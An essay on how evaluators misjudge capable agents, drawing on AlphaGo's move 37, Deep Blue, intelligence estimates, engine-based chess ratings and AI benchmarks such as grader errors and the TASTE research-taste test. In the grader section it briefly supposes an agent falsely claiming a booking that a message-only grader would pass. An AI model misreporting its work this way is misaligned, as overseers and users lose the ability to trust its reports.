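# How evaluators misjudge the capability of agents whose strategy they cannot follow

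## Evaluators, agents and the two ways to misjudge them

People often have to judge an agent's ability from behaviour they cannot explain, and they can mistake skill for error or error for skill. Two moves by game-playing programs illustrate these mistakes. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and a commentator took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have played the same move after one preliminary exchange. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was about to lose the first game of a match against the world champion Garry Kasparov when it made a move so odd that Kasparov's team reportedly stayed up that night looking for the logic in it. A bug had made the program play at random, as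 Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, explained to Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*.

An evaluator is a person or program that judges an agent's capability or intent, such as a commentator, an analyst, a tester or an automatic grader. An agent is anything the evaluator judges by its actions, such as a player, a program, a state or an AI system that carries out tasks.

Capability is what an agent can do under suitable conditions, which may differ from what it did on one occasion because performance varies. Arpad Elo, who devised the standard chess ratings, treated each game as a sample from a distribution of possible performances, and a player's true skill as the average of that distribution. AI agents also vary, even when they repeat an identical task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. If the attempts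 are independent, the chance that three out of three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Whether such an agent "can" do the task depends on what somebody needs from it. The first number matters to a company that lets the agent deal with customers, while the second matters to someone who can discard failed attempts and keep a successful one.

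The words "suitable conditions" in the definition also matter, because an agent may decline a task it could do, and an army's strength depends on whom it fights. In late 1990 American intelligence assessments concluded that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties, but the ground war was over in days. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a former Senate staffer's complaint that the committee reading those assessments never received information about the American side, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft. Without that information, the committee could not properly judge how Iraq's forces would fare.

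Underestimation means judging an agent less capable than it is, and overestimation means judging it more capable. Mistakes about intent, the goal that an agent's actions serve, do not fall on such a scale because there are many ways to be wrong about a goal. But mistakes about capability readily lead to mistakes about intent. For example, an analyst who thinks that a state cannot win a war will tend to conclude that it does not intend to start one.

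An evaluator does not follow an agent's strategy when they can neither predict its next action nor explain its last one. An evaluator can have one of these abilities without the other. A club player may fail to foresee a grandmaster's sacrifice but understand it three moves later, and someone who has watched a routine often enough can predict the next step without knowing its purpose. In both cases the evaluator still has some way to check their own opinion. When they can neither predict nor explain, a strange action is equally consistent with the agent knowing something they don't and with the agent having blundered, so they rely on what they already believed about the agent or wait to see the outcome.

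### What the evaluator has to go on

Among evaluators, chess and Go commentators have the easiest job. They see the whole board and every move, learn who won within hours, and are usually strong players themselves. One contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* describes the ordinary Go broadcast as a conversation between an expert and a partner who asks the audience's questions. The expert's word is normally final because nobody stronger is present to correct it. This works when the players are at about the expert's level. When one of them is far better, the expert is still treated as an authority, but there is no longer good reason for it. The final result doesn't show whether a particular move was good, because players can win despite bad moves and lose despite good ones.

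Intelligence analysts work with much less. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay on their trade by Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher. He argued that analysts are most useful where the available facts leave large gaps, and that on the gravest subjects the adversary works to widen those gaps through secrecy and to fill them with false information. Both happened before the war of October 1973. CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising, but they took the movements for training exercises or precautions against an Israeli attack, partly because they believed that Egypt could not go to war until it had rebuilt its air force. The Egyptian government had encouraged that belief while planning to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied missiles. On 6 October the agency told Henry Kissinger, the secretary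 of state, in its assessment that war was unlikely, some hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun.

In that case, the outbreak of war showed within a day that the analysts were wrong. Few of their judgements get such a clear test. A state can keep a weapon for decades without using it, and people who heed a warning may prevent the event that would have proved it right.

Testers of AI agents choose the task and can repeat it as often as they like, which neither a commentator nor an analyst can do. But they may get only a pass or a fail for each attempt, sometimes with a log of the agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models, an average of ten attempts per model at each exercise. Many of the logs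 were as long as a novel. The institute analysed them because a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. One agent in the study refused the task in 10% of attempts, and a tester with only the pass rate would have attributed those refusals to lack of skill.

### Ratings, engines, estimates and benchmarks

Each setting has its own instruments. In chess the standard measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating, a number that sums up the player's results against other rated players. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. If D is that difference, and a win counts 1 and a draw ½, then the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

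expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1/1.316, or 0.76. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), prints the same value in its table. People often call this expected score the probability of winning, but the two are equal only when there are no draws. A player who wins 52 games in a hundred and draws the other 48 also scores 0.76 per game. After each game the rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant, which FIDE sets at 10 for players who have reached a rating of 2400. With that constant, the higher-rated player in this example gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

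This arithmetic doesn't use the moves, so an evaluator who understands none of the play can still compute a rating. But an accurate rating takes many games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their 1997 match, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. FIDE's table converts that 58% score into a lead of 57 rating points. If one of Deep Blue's two wins had been a loss, the same table would have put Kasparov 57 points ahead. Today's best programs draw nearly all their games against one another, and the developers of the chess program Stockfish estimate that comparing them accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games. They add that ratings from different pools of players are hard to compare. Nobody can properly place Stockfish on the human scale, because humans would first need at least a handful of draws and wins against it, and it is now too strong for that.

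Stockfish is a chess engine, a program that analyses positions by looking ahead. It tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, gives each resulting position a value, and chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. It reports the value in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns. A value of +1.0 used to mean an advantage worth one extra pawn. In current versions it means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means both sides have equal chances and a draw is almost certain. The developers fitted this scale to games Stockfish played against itself, so it describes what would happen between two players of that strength. They note that a player can win from a position with a negative value against a weak opponent.

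An engine can measure how much a single move worsens a position, which a rating cannot do. If the best available move would have kept the position at +1.0 and the player's move lets it fall to +0.2, that move loses 0.8 of a pawn. Engines are much stronger evaluators than humans, but they are still fallible. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, centipawns are particular to each program, and Stockfish was once notorious for giving very high values to moderate advantages. Stockfish also discards more than 90% of the possible moves so that it can look far ahead, and as a result it overlooks some short forced checkmates that a simple exhaustive search would find sooner.

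Intelligence agencies have no equivalent of a rating. Their most formal product in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgement of how a national security matter is likely to develop. The National Intelligence Council, which produces these estimates, describes them as the intelligence community's most authoritative written judgements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over the text, and the heads of the agencies concerned consider it together with the Director of National Intelligence. An agency that disagrees can have its view included in the text or a footnote. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress.

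Estimates express doubt in words. The estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, whose main judgements the government published in December 2007, stated "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with "moderate-to-high confidence" that it was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. Unlike the first judgement, which is about what Iran had done, the second is about what it wanted, and later events may never show whether it was right. Negotiation among agencies doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The 2002 estimate on Iraq stated that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and parts of it turned out to be badly wrong. The Congressional Research Service's view was that the agencies had not adequately flagged how uncertain their evidence was.

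The corresponding instrument for AI agents is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, each with defined inputs and a criterion of success. A grader, which may be a piece of code, another AI model or a person, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of tasks passed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives the agent a problem that users reported in a popular piece of software and then runs the software's tests. The attempt passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the agent has broken nothing else. Unlike a chess result, which is determined by the rules of the game, a pass depends on what the grader's author thought to check.

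Graders can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a valid success that the grader marks as a fail. Anthropic reports a possible example in which its model Opus 4.5, working on a simulated flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the test allowed for. The grader failed it, though an airline might well agree with the grader. A false positive is an invalid result that the grader marks as a pass. For example, a booking agent can report that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the agent's message will pass it.

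### True capability against judged capability

The cases so far fall into a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Evaluator judges capability low | Evaluator judges capability high |
|---|---|---|
| **True capability is high** | Underestimation: AlphaGo's 37th move; Egypt's ability to go to war in 1973 | Correct judgement |
| **True capability is low** | Correct judgement | Overestimation: Deep Blue's random move; Iraq's army in 1990 |

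The dividing line between high and low capability depends on the question the evaluator wants answered. Deep Blue was good enough to win a match against the world champion, but not good enough to avoid mistakes. Campbell said in the interview with Foo that it "was very strong but wasn't that strong". The program belongs in the upper row for one question and the lower row for the other, so two people can agree on every fact about its play and still disagree about whether somebody overestimated it.

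An evaluator knows their own verdict on an agent but not whether it is right. Evidence of the agent's actual capability has to come from elsewhere, such as further games, a stronger engine, a war or a second look at the grading, and it may come years late or never. This makes it easy to look careful by avoiding one kind of error at the expense of the other. A tester who declares every agent incapable will never overestimate one, and an analyst who treats every foreign army as formidable will never underestimate one. Neither record is evidence of good judgement until someone has also counted the errors of the other kind.

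## What disagreement with an agent's moves says about its strength

An evaluator who cannot follow an agent's strategy usually still knows what they would have done in its place. A Go commentator has a move in mind before the player moves, and a scientist reading a research proposal has a view on whether the project is worth doing. Counting how often the agent chooses differently is an obvious way to judge it, but the count does not by itself show whether the agent is weaker or stronger than the evaluator, because they will disagree both when the agent makes a mistake the evaluator would avoid and when it avoids one the evaluator would make.

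Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a commentator watches an unknown player and considers it equally likely that the player is weaker than the commentator, equally strong, or stronger. Suppose also that an equal would choose a different move from the commentator's in 30% of positions, while a weaker player and a stronger one would each do so in 60%. The rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a disagreement under that hypothesis, then divides by the total. After one disagreement, the probability that the player is weaker is

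(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

The same arithmetic gives 0.2 for an equal and 0.4 for a stronger player. The commentator now has reason to think that the player is not an equal, but cannot tell whether the player is stronger or weaker. Watching more moves does not help. If the player disagrees with the commentator on six moves out of ten, the probabilities become 0.47 for a weaker player, 0.07 for an equal and 0.47 for a stronger player.

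A game's result can indicate whether the player is weaker or stronger than the commentator, although results have limits too. Suppose the player beats an opponent who is exactly as strong as the commentator. A weaker player would do this with probability 0.2, an equal with probability 0.5 and a stronger player with probability 0.8.

| The player is | Before any evidence | After one disagreement | After one disagreement and one win |
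|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stronger | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Few commentators start out as neutral as this one. Take a sceptic who gives the player a 60% chance of being weaker, 30% of being equal and 10% of being stronger. One disagreement raises the chance of "weaker" to 71% and the chance of "stronger" to 12%, so the odds between them stay at six to one. The sceptic may well feel, though, that the odd move has confirmed their opinion. After the win, the sceptic should still think "weaker" the most likely, at 44%.

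### How often engines choose the same moves as people

The disagreement rates in that example are invented, but there are real ones for chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict human players' moves, and first tested whether existing engines already did so. They took games from the website Lichess between players rated from 1100 to 1900 and left out openings and rushed moves, which gave them about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating groups. In each position they compared the human's move with the choice of Stockfish, which they had weakened by limiting its search depth, the number of single moves (plies) that the engine looks ahead.

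Stockfish's agreement with human players does not rise or fall steadily as it searches deeper and gets stronger. It chose the same move as players rated about 1900 in 39.1% of positions at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, 39.8% at depth 9, 40.6% at depth 11 and 41.1% at depth 15. A player of that level who ranked the versions by how often they chose his move would place depth 1 above the stronger depth 5. He would rank depths 11 and 15 correctly, but only by half a percentage point, although they differ considerably in strength. Strong versions even predicted weak humans' moves better than weak versions did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues concluded that the way Stockfish gets stronger is largely unrelated to the way people do.

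They also compared the engines with one another and found almost the same symmetry as in the invented example. Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 5, a much weaker player, in 47% of positions. It also matched the strongest version they tested of Leela, an open-source program built on the design of DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero and far stronger than any human, in 47% of positions. An evaluator with depth-15 Stockfish's opinions would therefore disagree with each of them in 53% of positions. Agreement is informative for the weakest players, since an early version of Leela that played almost at random matched depth-15 Stockfish in only 23% of positions.

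The invented figure of 30% for equals is probably too low for chess. The same team built Maia, a neural network trained to predict human moves. The version trained on 12 million games between players rated about 1900 still failed to predict 47% of such players' moves. If equals disagree that often, and the other two rates stay at 60%, one disagreement barely changes the commentator's probabilities, from a third each to 0.28 for an equal and 0.36 for each of the other two possibilities.

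### Ranking stronger players with a weaker judge

Counting disagreements has an obvious flaw, in that it treats a preference between two equally good moves like a blunder. The usual remedy is to weigh each disagreement by what it cost. Average loss per move is the mean gap, by a given judge's valuation, between the best available move and the move played:

average loss per move = (1/N) × Σ [V(best move) − V(move played)]

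N is the number of moves, V is the value the judge assigns to the position after a move, and "best" means best according to V. The loss is never negative, and the judge's own loss is zero by definition, however badly it plays.

In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), the computer scientists Guid and Bratko used this measure to compare players who had never met. They ran the games of world championship matches through the chess program Crafty, modified to search exactly 12 plies ahead. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss. Crafty's rating was at most about 2620, below that of many of the champions. If recognising good work takes the same skill as producing it, as the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued, the ranking should have been worthless.

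Many readers of the chess site ChessBase objected to ranking world champions by how closely their moves matched those of the chess engine Crafty. The fullest objection came from Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006). He argued that the method would put Crafty itself at the top of any list. He expected it to rank stronger engines roughly in reverse order, because the stronger an engine was, the less it would play like Crafty. He also gave examples of great moves that Crafty marked down. Bobby Fischer once captured on h5 with a rook against Bent Larsen, which according to Riis was the only clear way to win, but Crafty scored the move 0.41 of a pawn worse than its own choice. Garry Kasparov's bishop move to h6 against Nigel Short in 2001 was crushing and perhaps the only winning move, but Crafty scored it more than two pawns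 worse and did not list it among its twenty best. Riis suspected that Capablanca had come first in the ranking because he played simple chess of a kind that Crafty could evaluate well.

Neither of those games came from a title match, so neither was included in the ranking. A few examples also can't settle the matter, because it depends on how often such mistakes happen and which players they affect. Wrongly counting two pawns against a player adds 0.05 to their average loss per move over a 40-move game, but only 0.002 over a thousand moves.

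Bratko and Guid gave a first answer in a letter that ChessBase printed beneath Riis's article. They considered a simpler measure, the share of positions in which a player finds the best move. Let p be that share for the player and c the same share for the computer, and let every position offer n inferior moves. The computer credits the player with the best move in two cases: when both find it, and when both fall for the same inferior move. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves, the player's measured share is

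p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n.

In their example, the computer finds the best move 70% of the time and n is 10. Players who find it in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions are measured at 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are far too low, but the order is right, and the third player gains nothing from being as strong as the computer.

The formula supports a stronger conclusion than they drew. The measured share rises with the true share whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), that is, whenever the judge does better than picking moves at random. A bad judge only makes the measured differences smaller, so detecting them takes more data. To separate the 90% player from the 80% player by two standard errors, a perfect judge needs about 100 positions from each, the 70% judge about 430, and a judge that finds the best move only 30% of the time about 2,900.

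This seems to contradict the commentator's predicament, in which a stronger player disagreed as often as a weaker one. In the letter's model, stronger players always agree with the judge more often, so a disagreement is a sign of weakness. Suppose the judge finds the best move in 70% of positions, and a player is equally likely to be one who finds it in 50%, 70% or 90%. After one disagreement, the probability is 0.42 that the player is the weaker one, 0.33 that they are the judge's equal and 0.24 that they are the stronger one. The difference between the models is that the commentator's case assumes equally strong players mostly choose the same moves, mistakes included, while the letter assumes they make mistakes independently of each other.

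### When the ranking survives

The same point holds for average loss, and there it yields a condition that one can check. Let T be a player's true average loss, as a perfect judge would measure it, and let E be whatever an actual judge's wrong valuations add to that figure. The measured loss is then M = T + E, and for two players A and B

M(A) − M(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [E(A) − E(B)].

If the judge's errors are unrelated to who is playing, E is about the same for both players over many moves, and the last bracket vanishes. The ranking is then correct however large the errors are. If A is stronger but the judge's errors penalize A more, the ranking reverses once the extra penalty exceeds A's true advantage.

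Suppose A truly loses 0.08 of a pawn per move and B loses 0.12, and the judge's errors add 0.05 to each. The measured losses are 0.13 and 0.17, in the right order. Now suppose that one in 25 of A's moves is too deep for the judge, which wrongly scores each as a two-pawn loss, as Crafty did with Kasparov's bishop move. That adds 0.08 to A's measured loss, raising it to 0.21 and putting A behind B. The two would tie if the judge made this error on one in 50 of A's moves. With errors the size of Fischer's 0.41, it would take about one such move in ten for B to catch up. So a weaker judge can rank stronger players when the better player's advantage consists mainly of making fewer mistakes that the judge can detect, but not when it comes from moves too deep for the judge.

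The engine comparisons by McIlroy-Young and colleagues include both cases. The table shows the share of positions in which Stockfish at depth 1, a very weak judge, chose the same move as various other engines.

| Engines judged, from weakest to strongest | Agreement with Stockfish at depth 1 |
|---|---|
| Leela, five versions | 23%, 29%, 37%, 43%, 47% |
| Stockfish at depths 5, 9, 11 and 15 | 48%, 46%, 46%, 45% |

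Using agreement alone, this judge ranks the Leela versions in the right order and the deeper Stockfish versions in reverse or nearly reverse order. Stockfish at depth 9 also ranks stronger versions of itself in the wrong order, agreeing with depth 11 in 74% of positions and with depth 15 in only 63%. Neighbouring depths of the same program value positions in the same way and overlook many of the same things, so each plays more like its neighbours than like the best player. Leela learned chess separately, and as it improved it found more of the moves that even a one-ply search can find. Riis's prediction of a reversed ranking was therefore right for close relatives of the judge.

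In *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?*, Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested how much Crafty's ranking of the world champions depended on Crafty's own strength. They had it analyse the matches again at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. At every depth, Capablanca ranked first among the fourteen champions, and Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz also kept their places. Across 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of all combinations of sample and depth. They claimed a stable order only for pairs of players whose scores differed significantly.

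Those programs were all weaker versions of one program, so they could have shared its biases. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2011) added three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. The programs often disagreed about individual positions. For one position from a 1914 game, ten programs and versions searching 12 plies gave values from −0.35 to +0.20, a spread about four times Kasparov's average loss in the original study. Yet every program at every depth ranked Capablanca above a control group of more than 20,000 positions from other champions' games, the control group above Euwe, and Euwe above Steinitz.

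When Guid and Bratko analysed the moves of all fourteen champions with Rybka 3, the ranking stayed mostly the same. However, Crafty had placed Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov at all search depths, while Rybka 3 placed Kasparov ahead, and Fischer's result improved markedly. Guid and Bratko took this as a sign that a program's style affects the rankings to a limited extent, and noted that Karpov's and Kasparov's scores were close. The changes are also what the condition predicts if Riis was partly right, because Fischer and Kasparov were the two players whose moves he said Crafty misjudged, and both did better under the stronger program. The new ranking gave less support to his suspicion about Capablanca, who stayed in first place.

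Capablanca's low average loss still doesn't make him the best player of all time. Guid and Bratko stress that he tended to choose simple positions, where any player's losses are smaller, and using a stronger engine as the judge doesn't correct for that. In 2006 they devised a way to estimate each position's difficulty, but five years later they still considered the problem unsolved. They also warned against reading the scores as absolute. One ChessBase reader had calculated from Kasparov's score of 0.1292 that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves, a result the reader rightly called absurd. The score measures how far Kasparov's choices differ from Crafty's, and where they differ, Crafty's choice may be the wrong one.

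Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, later repeated the exercise with Stockfish, an engine stronger than any of the players it evaluated. According to CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017), he used it to evaluate more than two million positions from 26,000 games by all the world champions since Steinitz, which took 62,000 hours of computing time. From these he estimated how likely each player was to make a mistake in a given situation, then simulated matches between them. His predictions matched the results of real matches more accurately than predictions from Elo ratings did. Magnus Carlsen, who became champion after the period that Guid and Bratko covered, ranked first, and Fischer ranked third. The comparison with real matches is the important step because it tests the measure against something other than another engine's evaluations.

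Riis also argued that even a perfect judge would miss some of a great player's skill. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In a drawn position, all the moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent, but a great player facing a human picks the one most likely to lead that opponent into a mistake. A perfect judge would record no loss for this move or for a dull alternative that also keeps the draw, so the skill would not appear in the player's own average loss but, if anywhere, in the opponents' losses.

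### Experts and models as judges of research

Chess allows such checks because stronger judges exist and games have winners. Neither is available, at least not quickly, for judging which research is worth doing, so agreement with experts often has to serve as the measure of skill. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a test for AI safety research in *TASTE*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

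The raw judgements were hardly usable, because before discussion two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better in only 53% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only scores that researchers had revised after discussion and were strongly confident in. For the final test they also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals and allowed no proposal to appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preferences 77% of the time. They note that a stricter measure, which uses only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the recorded preferences in 60% of cases, and the other models they tested did no better than chance.

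Whether these results show that the models are worse judges of research than the experts depends on the same condition as in chess. Assume first that the experts' errors are independent, and let q be the chance that an expert prefers the better proposal. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 77% of the time, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77 and q is about 0.87. A model that agrees with such experts 60% of the time is right in about 64% of pairs. A model better than the experts would agree with them more than 77% of the time, so on this assumption a model that scores 60% can't be a better judge than they are.

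Without that assumption, a flawless model could score only 60%, but the recorded preferences would have to be wrong in 40% of pairs. If a second expert were equally unreliable and the two still agreed 77% of the time, both would have to be wrong together in about 29% of pairs, against 16% if they erred independently. That is a lot of shared error, but the test can't rule it out, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and may well have shared assumptions. In recordings of their discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, but a mistaken expectation that they all held would not have shown up as a disagreement.

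The models' inconsistency is better evidence that they judge poorly. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals in a pair, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and those that changed most tended to score worst. Deeper insight into research would not explain these changes, since the proposals stayed the same. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. This mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. According to the summary, Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where guessing would get about half. Hiding the question improved the models'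 scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

The way the proposals were produced may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and filtered them over several rounds, keeping those it rated best. The remaining differences in quality were therefore partly ones it had failed to detect, and similar models may miss them too. The researchers were limited by time, since they spent 90 minutes on each batch of fifteen proposals before discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

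Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, which may be bad luck, because with so few pairs each score has a margin of about ten points either way. A score far below 50% would be harder to explain by ignorance, because a judge choosing between two options has to know something to be wrong most of the time. Such a model would be applying a consistent standard opposed to the experts', and the test cannot show whose standard picks out the better research.

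*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AI systems' "experimental research taste" with that of human experts. It scores choices by the results they lead to rather than by experts' opinions, so a model that chooses better than the experts can score higher than they do. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline. This is compatible with Baig and colleagues' finding, because they did not test Opus 5.5, and choosing experiments with measurable results is a different task from choosing between proposals whose value may take years to appear.

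## Why strong but unfamiliar play looks like a mistake

When an evaluator and an agent disagree about one move, the disagreement does not show which of them is stronger, but evaluators usually draw a conclusion anyway. They judge moves by rules of thumb about good play, and a strong unfamiliar move usually breaks one of these rules, so it seems to lose something. An evaluator who blames the agent when the rule is wrong will underestimate the agent.

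Blaming the agent is often reasonable. Suppose that breaking a certain rule is a mistake in 99% of positions. It is tempting to conclude that any player who breaks it has blundered with 99% probability, but this is true only of players who break the rule as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Beginners may be like that. A professional might break it in one in 1,000 of the positions where it is right and in one in ten of those where it is wrong. When a professional breaks the rule, the chance that the rule was wrong is then

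(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.50.

For a stronger agent that errs as rarely as the professional but finds nine in ten of the exceptions, the chance is 0.90. These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. To interpret the move, the evaluator needs to know how strong the agent is, which is what they are trying to find out. A commentator who has mainly seen weak players break the rule will tend to assume 99% for everybody.

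### AlphaGo's 37th move

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Territory is easiest to surround along the edges, where the edge serves as a wall. Players count lines from the edge, so a row of stones on the third line encloses two points per stone, and a row on the fourth encloses three. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone, normally one on the third line, to press it towards the edge. A shoulder hit on the fifth line presses a stone on the fourth, so the opponent can build a row there and collect the extra point per stone. The attacker gains influence over the centre, which is harder to turn into points.

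On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a fifth-line shoulder hit, placing its stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth line from the right. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a computer scientist who had watched the game recalled first thinking it was a beginner's move, because Lee could extend along the fourth line and strengthen the whole right side. Lee felt that he had to defend the top instead, and in the endgame AlphaGo forced him back two lines on the right.

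Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, and Chris Garlock commentated on the main English-language broadcast. Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed somebody had relayed the move wrongly. He said that P7, which supports Black's stones at the lower right, would have been more normal. Inverse also reports that the announcers suspected Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who placed AlphaGo's stones, of misplacing this one. They trusted the rule so firmly that they doubted AlphaGo had chosen the move.

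Accounts differ on who made the best-known remark about the move, "I thought it was a mistake". The web page *Move 37* attributes it to Redmond. But a reporter at the match wrote that one commentator, a very talented player, called the move very surprising, and that the other then chuckled and said he had thought it was a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) names the two commentators as Redmond and Garlock, so the remark was almost certainly Garlock's. *Move 37* also wrongly places AlphaGo's move at K10, the centre of the board.

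Others thought the move was bad. In the Coconote transcript of the documentary about the match, a speaker says that people would never play there because it is bad, and adds, "We don't know why." AFP's *AI beats human Go grandmaster... again* (2016) quotes the Korean commentator Kim Seong-Ryong as saying that none of the 1,300 professionals in South Korea, Japan and China would have chosen one unexpected move in that game, but it does not identify the move. In a forum thread from the same day, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, the player Robert Jasiek disagreed with the critics. He pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had pressed opponents from even higher lines when building a large centre, and said Takemiya would probably approve.

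The documentary shows Lee smoking on a terrace while AlphaGo plays the move, according to a review in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*. This contradicts a popular story that he left the room in shock. He did find the move hard to answer, and took 12 to 15 minutes, depending on the account.

DeepMind had trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks on games between strong human players to predict which moves a person would play. That network put the chance of a human choosing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure measures only how rare the move was, since most of the 325 or so free points on the board were also rare choices because playing there was pointless. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same figure for Lee's 78th move in game 4, which helped him win his only game of the match.

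AlphaGo's search begins with the moves that people are likely to play, but that preference counts for less as it examines each move's consequences. Move 37 had a very low starting probability, so it needed a very high value to be chosen. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) traces that value to a second network, which had learned to predict the winner from games that AlphaGo played against itself. A commentator had a similar sense of what people play, but not the experience of those games. The move is quite ordinary for KataGo, which learned mainly from its own games. A recent version gives it a probability of about 25% before any search.

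Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, also thought the move odd at first. He told a reporter that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he called it beautiful. Fan had lost all five of his games against AlphaGo in October 2015 and then spent months advising DeepMind's team, so he had better reason than most to think that AlphaGo rarely blundered and often found exceptions to the usual principles of play.

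Judging moves one at a time can also be misleading. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) lists other conventions that AlphaGo broke in that game. At move 13 it left the lower side, where professionals would have extended first. At move 15 it played a small threat that players normally save for much later. In Kierulf's reading, moves 29 and 37 then made the earlier ones work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. A commentator who marked down move 15 when it was played would have penalized AlphaGo for the first part of a plan without crediting it for the rest.

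### Did people praise the move only because AlphaGo won?

Lee resigned 174 moves after the shoulder hit, and a sceptic can argue that people came to find the move beautiful because AlphaGo won. Some evidence supports this. Fan described his change of mind after the game, when he already knew the result. Google's report on the fifth game, which AlphaGo also won, says that an early AlphaGo move looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move", although Redmond, in the same report, compared it to AlphaGo's mistake in game 4.

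The sceptics are probably right that move 37 did not decide the game. DeepMind calls it pivotal, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes late in the game, when he had only a minute for each move. According to KataGo's main developer, strong modern programs hardly change their evaluation around move 37, and both players had other options about as good.

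It was still a good move. AI Sensei's KataGo analysis supports it, and that analysis does not depend on who won in 2016. This evidence is not fully independent, because both programs learned from their own games and may share some biases. But some of the praise came before the result. In the documentary's clips of live commentary, one speaker calls it the kind of move people play Go for, and another admits to not knowing whether it is good or bad, which was the most accurate judgment available at the time.

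### Points and the probability of winning

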